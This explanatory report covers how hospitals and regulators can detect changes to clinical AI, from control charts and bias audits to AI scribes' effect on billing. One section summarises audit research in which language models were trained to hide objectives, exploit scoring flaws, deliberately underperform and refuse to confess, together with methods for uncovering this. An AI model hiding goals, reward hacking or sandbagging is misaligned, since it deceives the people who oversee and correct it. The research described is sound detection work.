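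Case-mix adjustment compares the number of flags with the number expected for the patients who came. The hospital uses data from before any suspected change to estimate each kind of patient's chance of a flag, then adds up those chances across its current patients. Suppose the old model flagged 29 percent of older patients and 9 percent of younger ones. With 300 older and 700 younger patients, it would flag 87 + 63 = 150. If a new clinic nearby drew away older patients and the mix became 200 older and 800 younger, the same model would flag 58 + 72 = 130. A count of 130 would therefore match what the hospital should expect from the unaltered model after the shift, although it would be 20 too low for the original mix.

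*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, builds this adjustment into a CUSUM chart. For each type of finding on a scan, a logistic regression fitted to baseline cases estimates the probability p of a positive output from details such as age and sex. The chart then adds a weight for every scan. In the usual formula for such charts, the weight is:

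W = y × ln(R) − ln(1 − p + Rp)

Here y is 1 for a positive output and 0 for a negative one, and R is the change in the odds that the chart is designed to detect. FAMOS uses R = 2 for a doubling and R = 0.5 for a halving. The chart gives most weight to outputs that the old system was unlikely to give. With R = 0.5, a negative output adds 0.51 if the old system would have given a positive one 80 percent of the time, but only 0.01 if it would have done so 2 percent of the time.

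The method can adjust only for what staff record. A hospital should also avoid adjusting for anything the model influences. If nurses see the model's recommendation before assigning a triage level, adjusting for that level would hide the change the hospital is looking for.

### A frozen reference model

The hospital can run a second model on the same patients and never update it, instead of estimating what the old system would have done. In a week when patients are less sick, both models should flag fewer of them. If the vendor has raised its threshold, only the vendor's flags should fall.

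The comparison is also more sensitive than a simple count. Suppose the two models flag equal numbers on average but disagree about 40 patients a week, with each model flagging half of them. The difference between their counts has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3, and many seasonal swings cancel out. If the vendor's model then flags 10 fewer patients a week, the drop is 1.6 standard deviations. The same CUSUM would detect it in under five weeks, compared with ten weeks using the vendor's flags alone.

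The vendor's old version would make the best reference, but it may not be available. Independently trained models might be a substitute. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect bleeding in the skull and ran them alongside an FDA-cleared commercial tool on 2,919 head scans, without access to the tool's internal workings.

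Comparing the tool with five other models was meant to show radiologists how far to trust each result, not to detect updates. All five models agreed with the tool on 1,617 scans, or 55 percent. If that share dropped suddenly after an update, the tool would be a likely cause, since the other models had not changed. However, new scanner software could also reduce agreement by affecting the six models differently. Nor does agreement guarantee accuracy, since all six were wrong on 138 of the scans. The number of training scans needed may be the larger obstacle for most hospitals. The researchers used up to 18,370 and found that the benefits levelled off only after about 10,000.

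### Release dates and other hospitals

An abrupt change in the figures on the date of a software release suggests that the software is the cause, because a new threshold takes effect at once, while an ageing population alters the figures over years. The timing is not conclusive, since a new scanner, a revised guideline or a change of staff can also start on a particular day. Feng and colleagues advise monitoring teams to follow hospital announcements and mailing lists so that they know about such events.

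Testing for a break at a date chosen in advance gives stronger evidence than searching for one, because testing every week of the year produces more false alarms, as daily checks do. If a release was undisclosed, the hospital may have no date to test. It can then use the last week in which the CUSUM stood at zero as a rough estimate of when the change began, and ask what the vendor installed around that time.

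A vendor could also avoid an abrupt change by moving the threshold a little each week, so the hospital should keep comparing new counts with the original baseline rather than with last month's counts.

Hospitals still using the old version offer another comparison. If flags fall from 150 to 100 at the updated hospital and from 150 to 140 at similar hospitals without the update, a mild winter might explain the shared fall of 10. The estimated effect of the update is:

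(100 − 150) − (140 − 150) = −40

Comparing hospitals to detect an update assumes that they would otherwise have followed the same trend. It is safer to compare changes than levels, because hospitals often set different thresholds. The method fails if the vendor updates every customer on the same night.

In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) compared four US radiology centres using 36,581 results from their employer Therapixel's mammography tool. They correlated each centre's distribution of scores with a reference distribution. The correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, and they concluded that the tool was working as expected. They suggest using low correlations to trigger an alert. Such an alert might catch a malfunction that distorted the scores, but it would miss a change to the cut-off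 for acting on them, because that would not affect the correlations.

### When the model changes the outcomes

When a model's prediction prompts successful treatment, the predicted outcome does not occur. Feng and colleagues describe a tool that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Staff respond with fluids or drugs, the pressure holds, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the record. The researchers note that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

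In the triage example, a hospital that counts only patients who deteriorate would find that the original threshold caught 27 of 32, or 84 percent. The true sensitivity is 90 percent, because prompt care protected 18 other flagged patients. At the higher threshold, the apparent sensitivity is 24 of 34, or 71 percent, and the true sensitivity is 80 percent. The hospital would therefore measure a loss of 14 points instead of the real 10. Apparent sensitivity would also fall if the treatment improved while the model stayed the same.

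Withholding the model's output from a random group of patients would solve the statistical problem, but Feng and colleagues say that the ethics need examination. Statistical corrections don't require this, but they rest on strong assumptions that must hold continuously. For triage, it is more practical to have clinicians assess a sample of patients using what staff knew on arrival, without seeing the model's output or what happened next.

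Retraining on such records can also damage a model. ACP Internist describes a simulation that used data from 130,000 critical care admissions and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. After one retraining, a mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, its ability to recognise patients not at risk. In another scenario, researchers built a mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use, and the new model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When both models were in use, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

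A vendor could make its product worse by retraining it in good faith on data from hospitals that use it. Researchers have recommended recording how and when predictions influence doctors' decisions, because most of the proposed remedies depend on that information.

### Checking a haemorrhage tool against radiology reports

In radiology, a specialist usually examines every scan anyway, so the written report can serve as a quick check on the AI. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) tested this on 332,809 head scans from 37 US practices. A tool made by Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them for bleeding, and a version of ChatGPT extracted the radiologists' conclusions from the reports.

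Radiologists reviewed 200 of the cases by hand and found that ChatGPT had misread only one report. The reports supported only about 60 percent of Aidoc's flags. Most of the disagreements were false alarms by Aidoc, but Carey reports in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that some, apparently seven of the 200 cases, were real haemorrhages that the radiologists had missed. Philips scanners were associated with about seven times the odds of a false alarm, so a hospital that bought new scanners could see its results change without any change in the software.

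The 200 cases all came from scans that Aidoc had flagged, so they can show how many flags are correct but not how many haemorrhages the tool misses. If a vendor raised the threshold, the share of correct flags would probably rise and the tool would look better. A monitor therefore needs to sample unflagged scans too. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes a Stanford project that included unflagged scans and found that a commercial tool had missed 206 of 567 scans with bleeding. The team's own model, which measures how far a scan differs from normal ones, could raise sensitivity from 64 to 75 or 81 percent, with moderately more false alarms.

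In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine language models to read reports on 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals, and checked a tool from Viz.ai against those reports. Of the 1,726 reports that radiologists reviewed by hand, 14 percent were too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. Some of the language models mistook bruising on the scalp for bleeding inside the skull.

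The researchers then compared the tool's results with four versions of the ground truth, each produced by a different language model or combination of models. The tool and the scans stayed the same, but the tool's score ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital that switched language models could therefore mistake the resulting change in score for a change in the tool. Storing the language model locally reduces this risk because no outside company can update it.

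The radiologists in this study could also see the tool's results before they wrote their reports, which may have made their reports agree with the tool more often. If a retuned tool stopped flagging faint bleeds and radiologists relied on it, both could miss the same patients, and the monitor would record this as agreement.

### How many hospitals monitor

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report some monitoring after launch, but in the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, 18 percent did not know whether they did any. Interviews with 16 radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* suggest that much of the work is manual. Periodic reviews of past cases were popular, while automated and statistical methods were rare. Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, but Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) there say in *State of the AI* that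 the focus on monitoring increased only recently and that few reports of practical experience exist.

Manufacturers may not monitor their tools after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found plans for such surveillance in only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. They propose separate tests for whether the data have shifted and whether performance has fallen by more than a preset tolerance, each with a known error rate. Measuring performance requires correct answers to compare with the model's outputs, and they acknowledge that those answers are often late, costly or missing.

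Feng and colleagues want hospitals to create dedicated units for this work. A vendor can pool data from many hospitals, which helps it detect problems that one hospital would miss, but it has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product. Feng and colleagues expect hospitals and vendors to share the work. They also argue that an independent body should monitor algorithms nationally, and that regulators should be able to suspend an algorithm's licence if its performance drifts substantially at several sites.

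## Working out what a change favours

A replay or a control chart can show that a triage model now flags fewer patients, but not what the reduction is for. Several objectives can lead to the same outputs, and a threshold is the simplest example. A model that states risks should flag a patient when the expected harm of missing them exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. If M is the harm of missing an urgent patient and F is the harm of a false alarm, the two balance at a threshold t where:

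M / F = (1 − t) / t

At a threshold of 10 percent, one missed patient counts as much as nine false alarms, and at 20 percent, as much as four. If the stated risks are accurate, a vendor that raises the threshold from 10 to 20 percent has given missed patients less weight.

The vendor may have wanted shorter queues or less alarm fatigue, in which staff ignore alerts because there are too many, and the flags would be the same either way. Or the old scores may have been too high. If patients with a stated risk of 20 percent really had a risk of 10 percent, the new threshold would restore the nine-to-one balance that the hospital thought it had bought. The hospital can check this last explanation by counting how many patients in its old records with a stated risk of 20 percent needed urgent care, but that count can't show whether the vendor wanted shorter queues or less alarm fatigue. Changes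 that affect some kinds of patient more than others leave more evidence.

### Paired cases

An investigator can copy a stored case, alter one fact that has no bearing on how sick the patient is, and send both versions to the system. The fact might be the patient's insurer, the hour of arrival or the number of free beds. If the answers differ, the system is responding to that fact. Running the same pairs before and after an update shows whether the update introduced the response:

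effect = (new, beds full − new, beds free) − (old, beds full − old, beds free)

Each term is the share of cases flagged. A hospital might prepare 400 cases, each in one version with beds free and another with every bed full, and get these results:

| Flags among 400 cases | Beds free | Beds full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| New version | 76 | 55 | −21 |

The effect is −21 − (−1) = −20 cases, or −5 percentage points. If it comes from 20 different cases and the results for the other 380 pairs are unchanged, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −7.1 to −2.9 points. The new version also flags four fewer patients when beds are free, which crowding cannot explain. Like the audit set, the pairs need to be run for the first time when the hospital accepts the system.

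Clinicians should first confirm that the altered fact is irrelevant. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers should not differ for 91 percent of paired questions, which leaves some pairs where a difference could be justified. The investigator also needs harmless control edits, such as listing two symptoms in the opposite order, because *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that language models' clinical recommendations shift with superficial changes in how a case is presented. If reordering symptoms changes as many answers as stating that the beds are full, the investigator can conclude that the system is unstable but cannot conclude anything about the effect of crowding.

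The hospital can vary only the facts the system receives. The commercial triage model described at the start of this report does not receive the patient's insurer or the number of free beds. Age could serve as a rough substitute for the insurer, since most Americans qualify for Medicare at 65. A large jump in score between otherwise identical patients aged 64 and 65 would deserve an explanation, though some clinical rules also use 65 as a cut-off.

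A paired test also misses any change that treats both versions of a case alike. Raising the threshold for everyone could double the number of missed patients, and the test could still show an effect of zero.

### Paired tests of medical language models

The largest studies with this design vary patients' social traits. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint, Omar, Soffer and colleagues asked nine language models about triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment in 500 emergency cases. Each case had a control version without social details and 23 versions that each added one such detail, such as income, race or homelessness. The published study used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended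 CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as rich, and more often advised no further tests for those described as poor.

The size of the effect depended on the question. In the preprint, only two of the nine models showed significant differences in triage, with urgency scores about 3 percent higher for some groups. But GPT-4o was 73 percent more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. Omar and colleagues measured bias as the absolute difference between a group's average and the control's. This captures how far a model departs from equal treatment but not the direction, which an investigator also needs to work out who gains.

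Small studies can easily miss such effects. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases in 16 versions each. Mentioning trouble with insurance, transport or work did not significantly change its advice. But in one of the two tests, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.13 to 1.95, so the data were compatible with anything from a large decrease in the odds to almost a doubling. Only a friend or relative playing down the symptoms had a significant effect, and in borderline cases the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent.

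*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also varied insurance status and found that Qwen, a Chinese model, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often. None of these studies suggests that a developer wanted the differences, which a model can pick up from its training data.

A more recent experiment tested a commercial influence directly. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by doctors, with and without a clearly labelled drug advertisement. The advertisement raised the share of answers in which the models chose the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 percent. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the study, adds that the effect exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models, while the three most advanced Claude models tested showed no clear effect.

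The advertisement changed which acceptable drugs the models recommended but did not lead them to recommend unsuitable ones. Only 30 percent of the answers mentioned the advertisement. A reviewer who checked each answer against treatment guidelines would therefore have found nothing wrong, although the pairs showed a clear preference. A vendor paid to favour one drug could produce the same pattern with a line in the system prompt. The hospital couldn't remove that line to make a pair, so it would have to compare the drug's share of recommendations before and after the update.

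### Equal scores, unequal need

An investigator can also compare patients to whom the system gave the same score. If the score measures need, patients with equal scores should turn out equally ill on average, whichever group they belong to:

average need (score s, group A) = average need (score s, group B)

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, applied this test to commercial software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. At the academic hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for this extra care. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, their doctors were asked to consider it. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

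At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

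The program did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. By predicting costs accurately, the program therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

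The same contrast could help identify what a retuned system predicts. The investigator compares the score with several outcomes and looks for the one it matches equally well in every group. If a triage score matched the need for intensive care equally well in every group before an update, but matched only length of stay that consistently afterwards, the vendor might have swapped the training label.

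Obermeyer and colleagues knew the program's label because they had its inputs, outputs and objective function. Without these, they write, outsiders "can only guess" at the mechanism. They also trained three models on the same data, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each model still predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a general accuracy figure would have been little help in detecting this difference.

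Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose patients at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 percent. The researchers treated the bias as inadvertent, and predicting cost was standard in the industry. No one had retuned the program, and the bias came from its original label.

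This test has the usual weaknesses of outcome data, which arrive late and which treatment can distort. It also can't detect a moved threshold.

### Which cases changed

After a replay, the hospital can compare the cases whose outputs changed with similar cases whose outputs stayed the same. Suppose it replays 200 borderline cases that the old version flagged, and the new version drops 35 of the flags. Clinicians have already judged how urgent each case was, and the hospital knows how long each patient stayed.

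| Flags lost | Long stay | Short stay |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Not urgent | 18 of 60 (30%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Patients with long stays lost their flags six times as often as those with short stays. Urgency made no difference once length of stay was taken into account. A change meant to remove false alarms should have removed more flags from the bottom row than from the top row.

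Real results are rarely this tidy, so an analyst would usually fit a logistic regression:

log odds (flag lost) = a + b × urgency + c × length of stay

Here b measures how strongly the lost flags are associated with clinical need, and c how strongly they are associated with length of stay. The analyst could replace length of stay with expected payment to test for a revenue motive, although billing patterns need separate checks.

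Sicker patients usually stay longer and cost more, so it is hard to tell whether a system favours need, time or money. An audit set can separate the three if it includes enough unusual cases in which they differ. For example, a patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day, while a stable patient with nobody to care for them at home may occupy a bed for a week. A system that ranks the stable patient higher is probably predicting something other than urgency.

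The hospital should choose which variables to test before it looks at the results, because testing many variables makes a false alarm more likely, just as watching many control charts does.

Even a clear pattern can benefit several parties. A shorter urgent queue may help nurses, the urgent patients who remain in it, and the hospital, which can treat and bill more patients. The vendor gains directly only if its fees or sales depend on throughput. A regulator, unlike a single hospital, could compare customers on different contracts. If only hospitals that pay the vendor per visit received the change, the payment terms would be a more plausible explanation.

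### Audits for hidden objectives

AI researchers have studied a harder version of this problem by planting objectives in language models and asking auditors to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

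Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, self-promotion and a preference for Russia's interests. They had trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations, and had then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator made ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any was right.

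| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, including setting the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three special prompting tools run by a helper model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus tools that read or alter the model's internals (document-trained models, weaker concealment) | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |
| The same internal tools (conversation-trained models, weaker concealment) | About 34%, with or without them |

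The special tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with chosen words. Access to the model's internals helped less than these tools. Against models with the stronger concealment training, access to the internals lowered the success rate by an average of three to four points. The investigator sometimes followed false leads or failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same access.

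Behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery, were easy to find by chatting, but those that depended on the user were harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. A triage tool that treated one insurer's patients differently would present a similar problem.

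A hospital testing a finished scribe has less access than the first row of the table assumes, because it normally can't chat freely with the underlying model or set the system prompt. The success rates are also an imperfect guide to clinical audits. None of the planted behaviours concerned triage or billing, and all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

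### Comparing a model's internals before and after

The AuditBench investigator saw only the altered model. A regulator with the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, could compare the old and new versions directly. Minder and colleagues developed one such method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). It uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads a text. The analyst runs both versions on the same ordinary passages and averages the difference at each of the first few positions:

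δ = average over passages of (new activation − old activation)

Retraining a model on a narrow subject shifts its activations even when it processes text about something else. To interpret this shift, δ, the analyst converts it into the words it makes more likely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the analyst can also add a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the retraining. A second AI model processes the results and describes what the retraining was for. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this identified the subject significantly more accurately than prompting did.

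The method also worked when the researchers compared the retrained model with its base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. A regulator might therefore not need the vendor's previous version if the product was built on a public model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses only neutral prompts that never mention the hidden subject, to avoid giving the answer away. The same precaution would be sensible in an audit.

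These comparisons have two limits. The models in the experiments had learned one narrow thing, and a broad update might leave a less clear trace. If the vendor changed only a threshold or a system prompt, the weights are identical, so δ is zero. The regulator would then need the settings files, where the change might be a single line.

A regulator with both the weights and the settings could also swap one part at a time. Suppose a chat-based triage tool used to send 30 percent of test cases to the emergency department and now sends 21 percent. The old weights with the new prompt send 22 percent, and the new weights with the old prompt send 29 percent. The new prompt therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall, and the regulator can read it. If the vendor also handed over its training data, the regulator could retrain the model with a different label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and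 see whether the pattern disappeared. A hospital with black-box access can't swap parts, read the prompt or retrain the model.

### Evidence of purpose

A finding supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. In odds form:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | explanation 1) / P(finding | explanation 2)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a change was meant to speed up patient flow rather than reduce false alarms. Paired cases then show that patients lose their flags only when the beds are full. If that result is 20 times as likely under the first explanation, the odds become 20 to 4, a probability of 83 percent. The figure of 20 is a judgement that the vendor may dispute, but a response to crowding is hard to explain as a correction of false alarms.

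The same calculation shows why outputs rarely establish intent. One vendor might train a model on length of stay in order to clear beds. Another might choose the same label because the data were easy to get, without considering the effect on urgent patients. Both models would give identical answers, so the ratio is 1 and further test cases would not change the odds. Only company documents or testimony, like the correspondence in the Practice Fusion case, can distinguish the two motives.

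The vendor's response to a complaint can also help indicate whether a harmful pattern was a mistake. The manufacturer in the Obermeyer study checked the finding on its own data and helped to develop a fix, which fits an honest mistake. A hospital that finds a harmful pattern should report it to the vendor in writing, with the test cases that show it but not the rest of the audit set. If the vendor then leaves the change in place, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the pattern.

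## Checking whether a documentation system has shifted toward higher billing

An AI scribe can increase what a hospital bills without writing anything plainly false. It may list one more chronic condition, or omit the word "probable" from a diagnosis. To find out whether a vendor has adjusted a scribe to do this more often, an auditor has to follow visits from the conversation to the bill and see where the amount goes up.

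### How a note becomes a bill

A US doctor bills an office visit at one of several levels, coded 99211 to 99215 for established patients and 99202 to 99205 for new ones. Since 2021, the level has depended mainly on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* by Trilliant Health, a healthcare analytics company. Trilliant gives an example in which one wrong code might add $10 to $40 to a bill.

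Insurers usually pay a fixed amount for a hospital stay, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many groups have tiers, and a single secondary diagnosis can move a stay into a higher-paying tier (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*). The higher payment is meant to cover the extra care that patients with complications need.

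Under risk adjustment, Medicare also pays private health plans more for members with diagnoses in the hierarchical condition categories. A doctor's practice gains only if its contract with the plan gives it a share of the increase.

A scribe can influence these payments through what it includes in the note. If a doctor remarks that a patient's diabetes is stable, the scribe may list diabetes as a condition addressed at the visit or leave it out. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed online discussions in which many clinicians valued scribes less for speed than for complete notes, coding support and wording that satisfies payment rules.

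A scribe can also affect billing by making a diagnosis sound more certain than it was. *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), an article from HCC Buddy, a trade site for coders, sets out the relevant rules. In a clinic, coders may not code a diagnosis that the note calls probable or suspected, and must code the symptom instead. For inpatient stays, they code an uncertain diagnosis as if it were established. If a scribe turns "probable pneumonia" into "pneumonia", a clinic may bill for pneumonia instead of a cough, while a hospital could have coded pneumonia either way.

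The code suggestions and documentation prompts described earlier can also raise a bill. A prompt before or during the visit to ask about a particular condition differs from most of these features because it changes the conversation itself. If the doctor asks about the patient's kidneys because of a prompt, the note will accurately report that discussion.

### Bills after hospitals adopted scribes

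Trilliant examined insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. The share of visits billed at the top two levels rose at all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and roughly 12 to 20 for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5 percent to 80 percent by 2024.

These figures are weak evidence of how scribes affect billing, because Trilliant had no comparison group and most of the period came before scribes were common. The billing rules also changed in 2021, in the middle of the period. Trilliant's earlier work also found that the share of visits billed as 99214 rose across US physician offices generally, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45 percent in 2023.

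A study at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted one of two commercial scribes. It compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks, which removes the effect of any new rule that applied to everyone. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars.

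Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they otherwise would have (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75). UCSF puts the increase at 5.8 percent, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. Adopters also saw 2.8 percent more patients, so roughly half of the increase came from extra visits and the rest from about 3 percent higher billing per visit (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.03).

Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims. UCSF reasonably takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards, but insurers at most compare the claim with the note. They don't hear the conversation, so they would not detect a note that overstated the visit. The wound-care company Vohra's software allegedly produced such notes, along with bills that matched them.

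The researchers also adjusted for each patient's other illnesses over the previous year, and such adjustments usually rely on coded diagnoses. If scribes led doctors to code more conditions, the adjustment would hide part of the increase.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, reported a larger figure in October 2026. According to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), one health system in the institute's report gained $1,004 a month in revenue per provider. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. UCSF priced its RVUs at Medicare rates, and private insurers usually pay more, which may explain part of the difference. The larger figure also comes from a single system and doesn't show how much of the gain came from additional patients.

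### The insurers' analyses

The most detailed claims evidence comes from the data company of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers that pay these bills. Wennberg and colleagues studied commercial hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of admissions coded as complex grew fastest, it rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. In the rest, it rose by 4.2 points, to 55.4 percent. The first group started lower, so some of its growth may have been catching up, but it finished well above the others.

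To estimate the cost, the researchers asked what the later admissions would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level:

extra spending = admissions × (share now − share before) × (complex price − simple price)

If the share of complex cases among 10,000 admissions rises from 50 to 55 percent, and the price of a complex case is $6,000 higher, the extra spending is 500 × $6,000, or $3 million. The formula excludes price increases, but it attributes every additional complex case to coding, including any in which the patient really was sicker.

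The researchers therefore looked for a diagnosis whose treatment would show up in claims. They chose anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion. At the hospitals where use of this diagnosis code grew fastest, it rose from 4 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

This is suggestive but ambiguous. Milder anaemia is usually treated with iron, so more thorough recording would add many patients who never needed a transfusion. By the end, the fast-growing hospitals had about one transfusion for every ten anaemia codes, compared with about one for every seven or eight at the others. Hospitals that had long coded more anaemia also transfused only a small fraction of those patients.

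A chart audit provided stronger evidence. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. A local Blue Cross plan reviewed cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent met clinical criteria for the condition. The plan had a financial interest in the result and did not say how many charts it reviewed. Even so, it is hard to attribute the rise to better record-keeping when so few of the reviewed cases met the criteria.

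The association published a further analysis in September 2026. The share of inpatient cases billed as medically complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025, according to *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026). The association estimated the additional cost to Blue Cross plans at $942 million, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the association's explanation that such diagnoses may come from "single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to find.

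Neither set of figures separates the effect of AI from other causes. In the March study, Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from the timing, surveys and press releases about vendors' contracts. They don't compare hospitals using a given tool with similar hospitals without it. They also cite research showing that hospitals were already coding more severe illness between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI was available.

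### Whether drafts overstate certainty

If AI scribes exaggerate, clinicians' corrections to their drafts should show it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for such corrections at the University of California, Irvine. They compared AI drafts from two vendors' products with the signed versions of 62,811 sections of outpatient notes. They then searched for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe", in the passages that clinicians had rewritten.

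In 4,803 sections, the rewritten passages contained a hedge where the draft had none, and in 3,135 the reverse happened. McNemar's formula from the replay tests gives about 350, far more than chance would produce, although it treats sections by the same clinician as independent. In the other 87 percent, whether the passages contained a hedge did not change.

The study's findings are consistent with drafts sounding too sure, but they are weaker evidence about billing than they first appear. The most common substitution was "likely" to "possibly", and a clinic can't code a diagnosis described with either word, so that edit would not make a diagnosis codable or uncodable. The list of hedges includes everyday words such as "or" and "if", and clinicians' replacements had more room for such words because they were longer than the original text. The researchers did not examine bills or count the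 drafts that clinicians signed without correcting an overconfident diagnosis.

### Upcoding or fuller records

Insurers mostly interpret the increases as upcoding. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports a PwC survey in which nearly 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising commercial costs. These rankings are insurers' opinions and don't establish what caused the increases. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, a vice president of the Blue Cross association, acknowledged that there "may be an element of correct coding" but considered upcoding more likely.

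Hashmi argued that two similar hospitals treating similar patients should not diverge in their billing. Vendors' marketing gives some support to the suspicion that documentation systems could cause such a divergence. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, a policy brief, quotes the scribe company Ambience Healthcare saying in 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". It also argues that basic transcription has become a cheap commodity, so vendors now compete on what their products do after transcription, including support for more complex codes.

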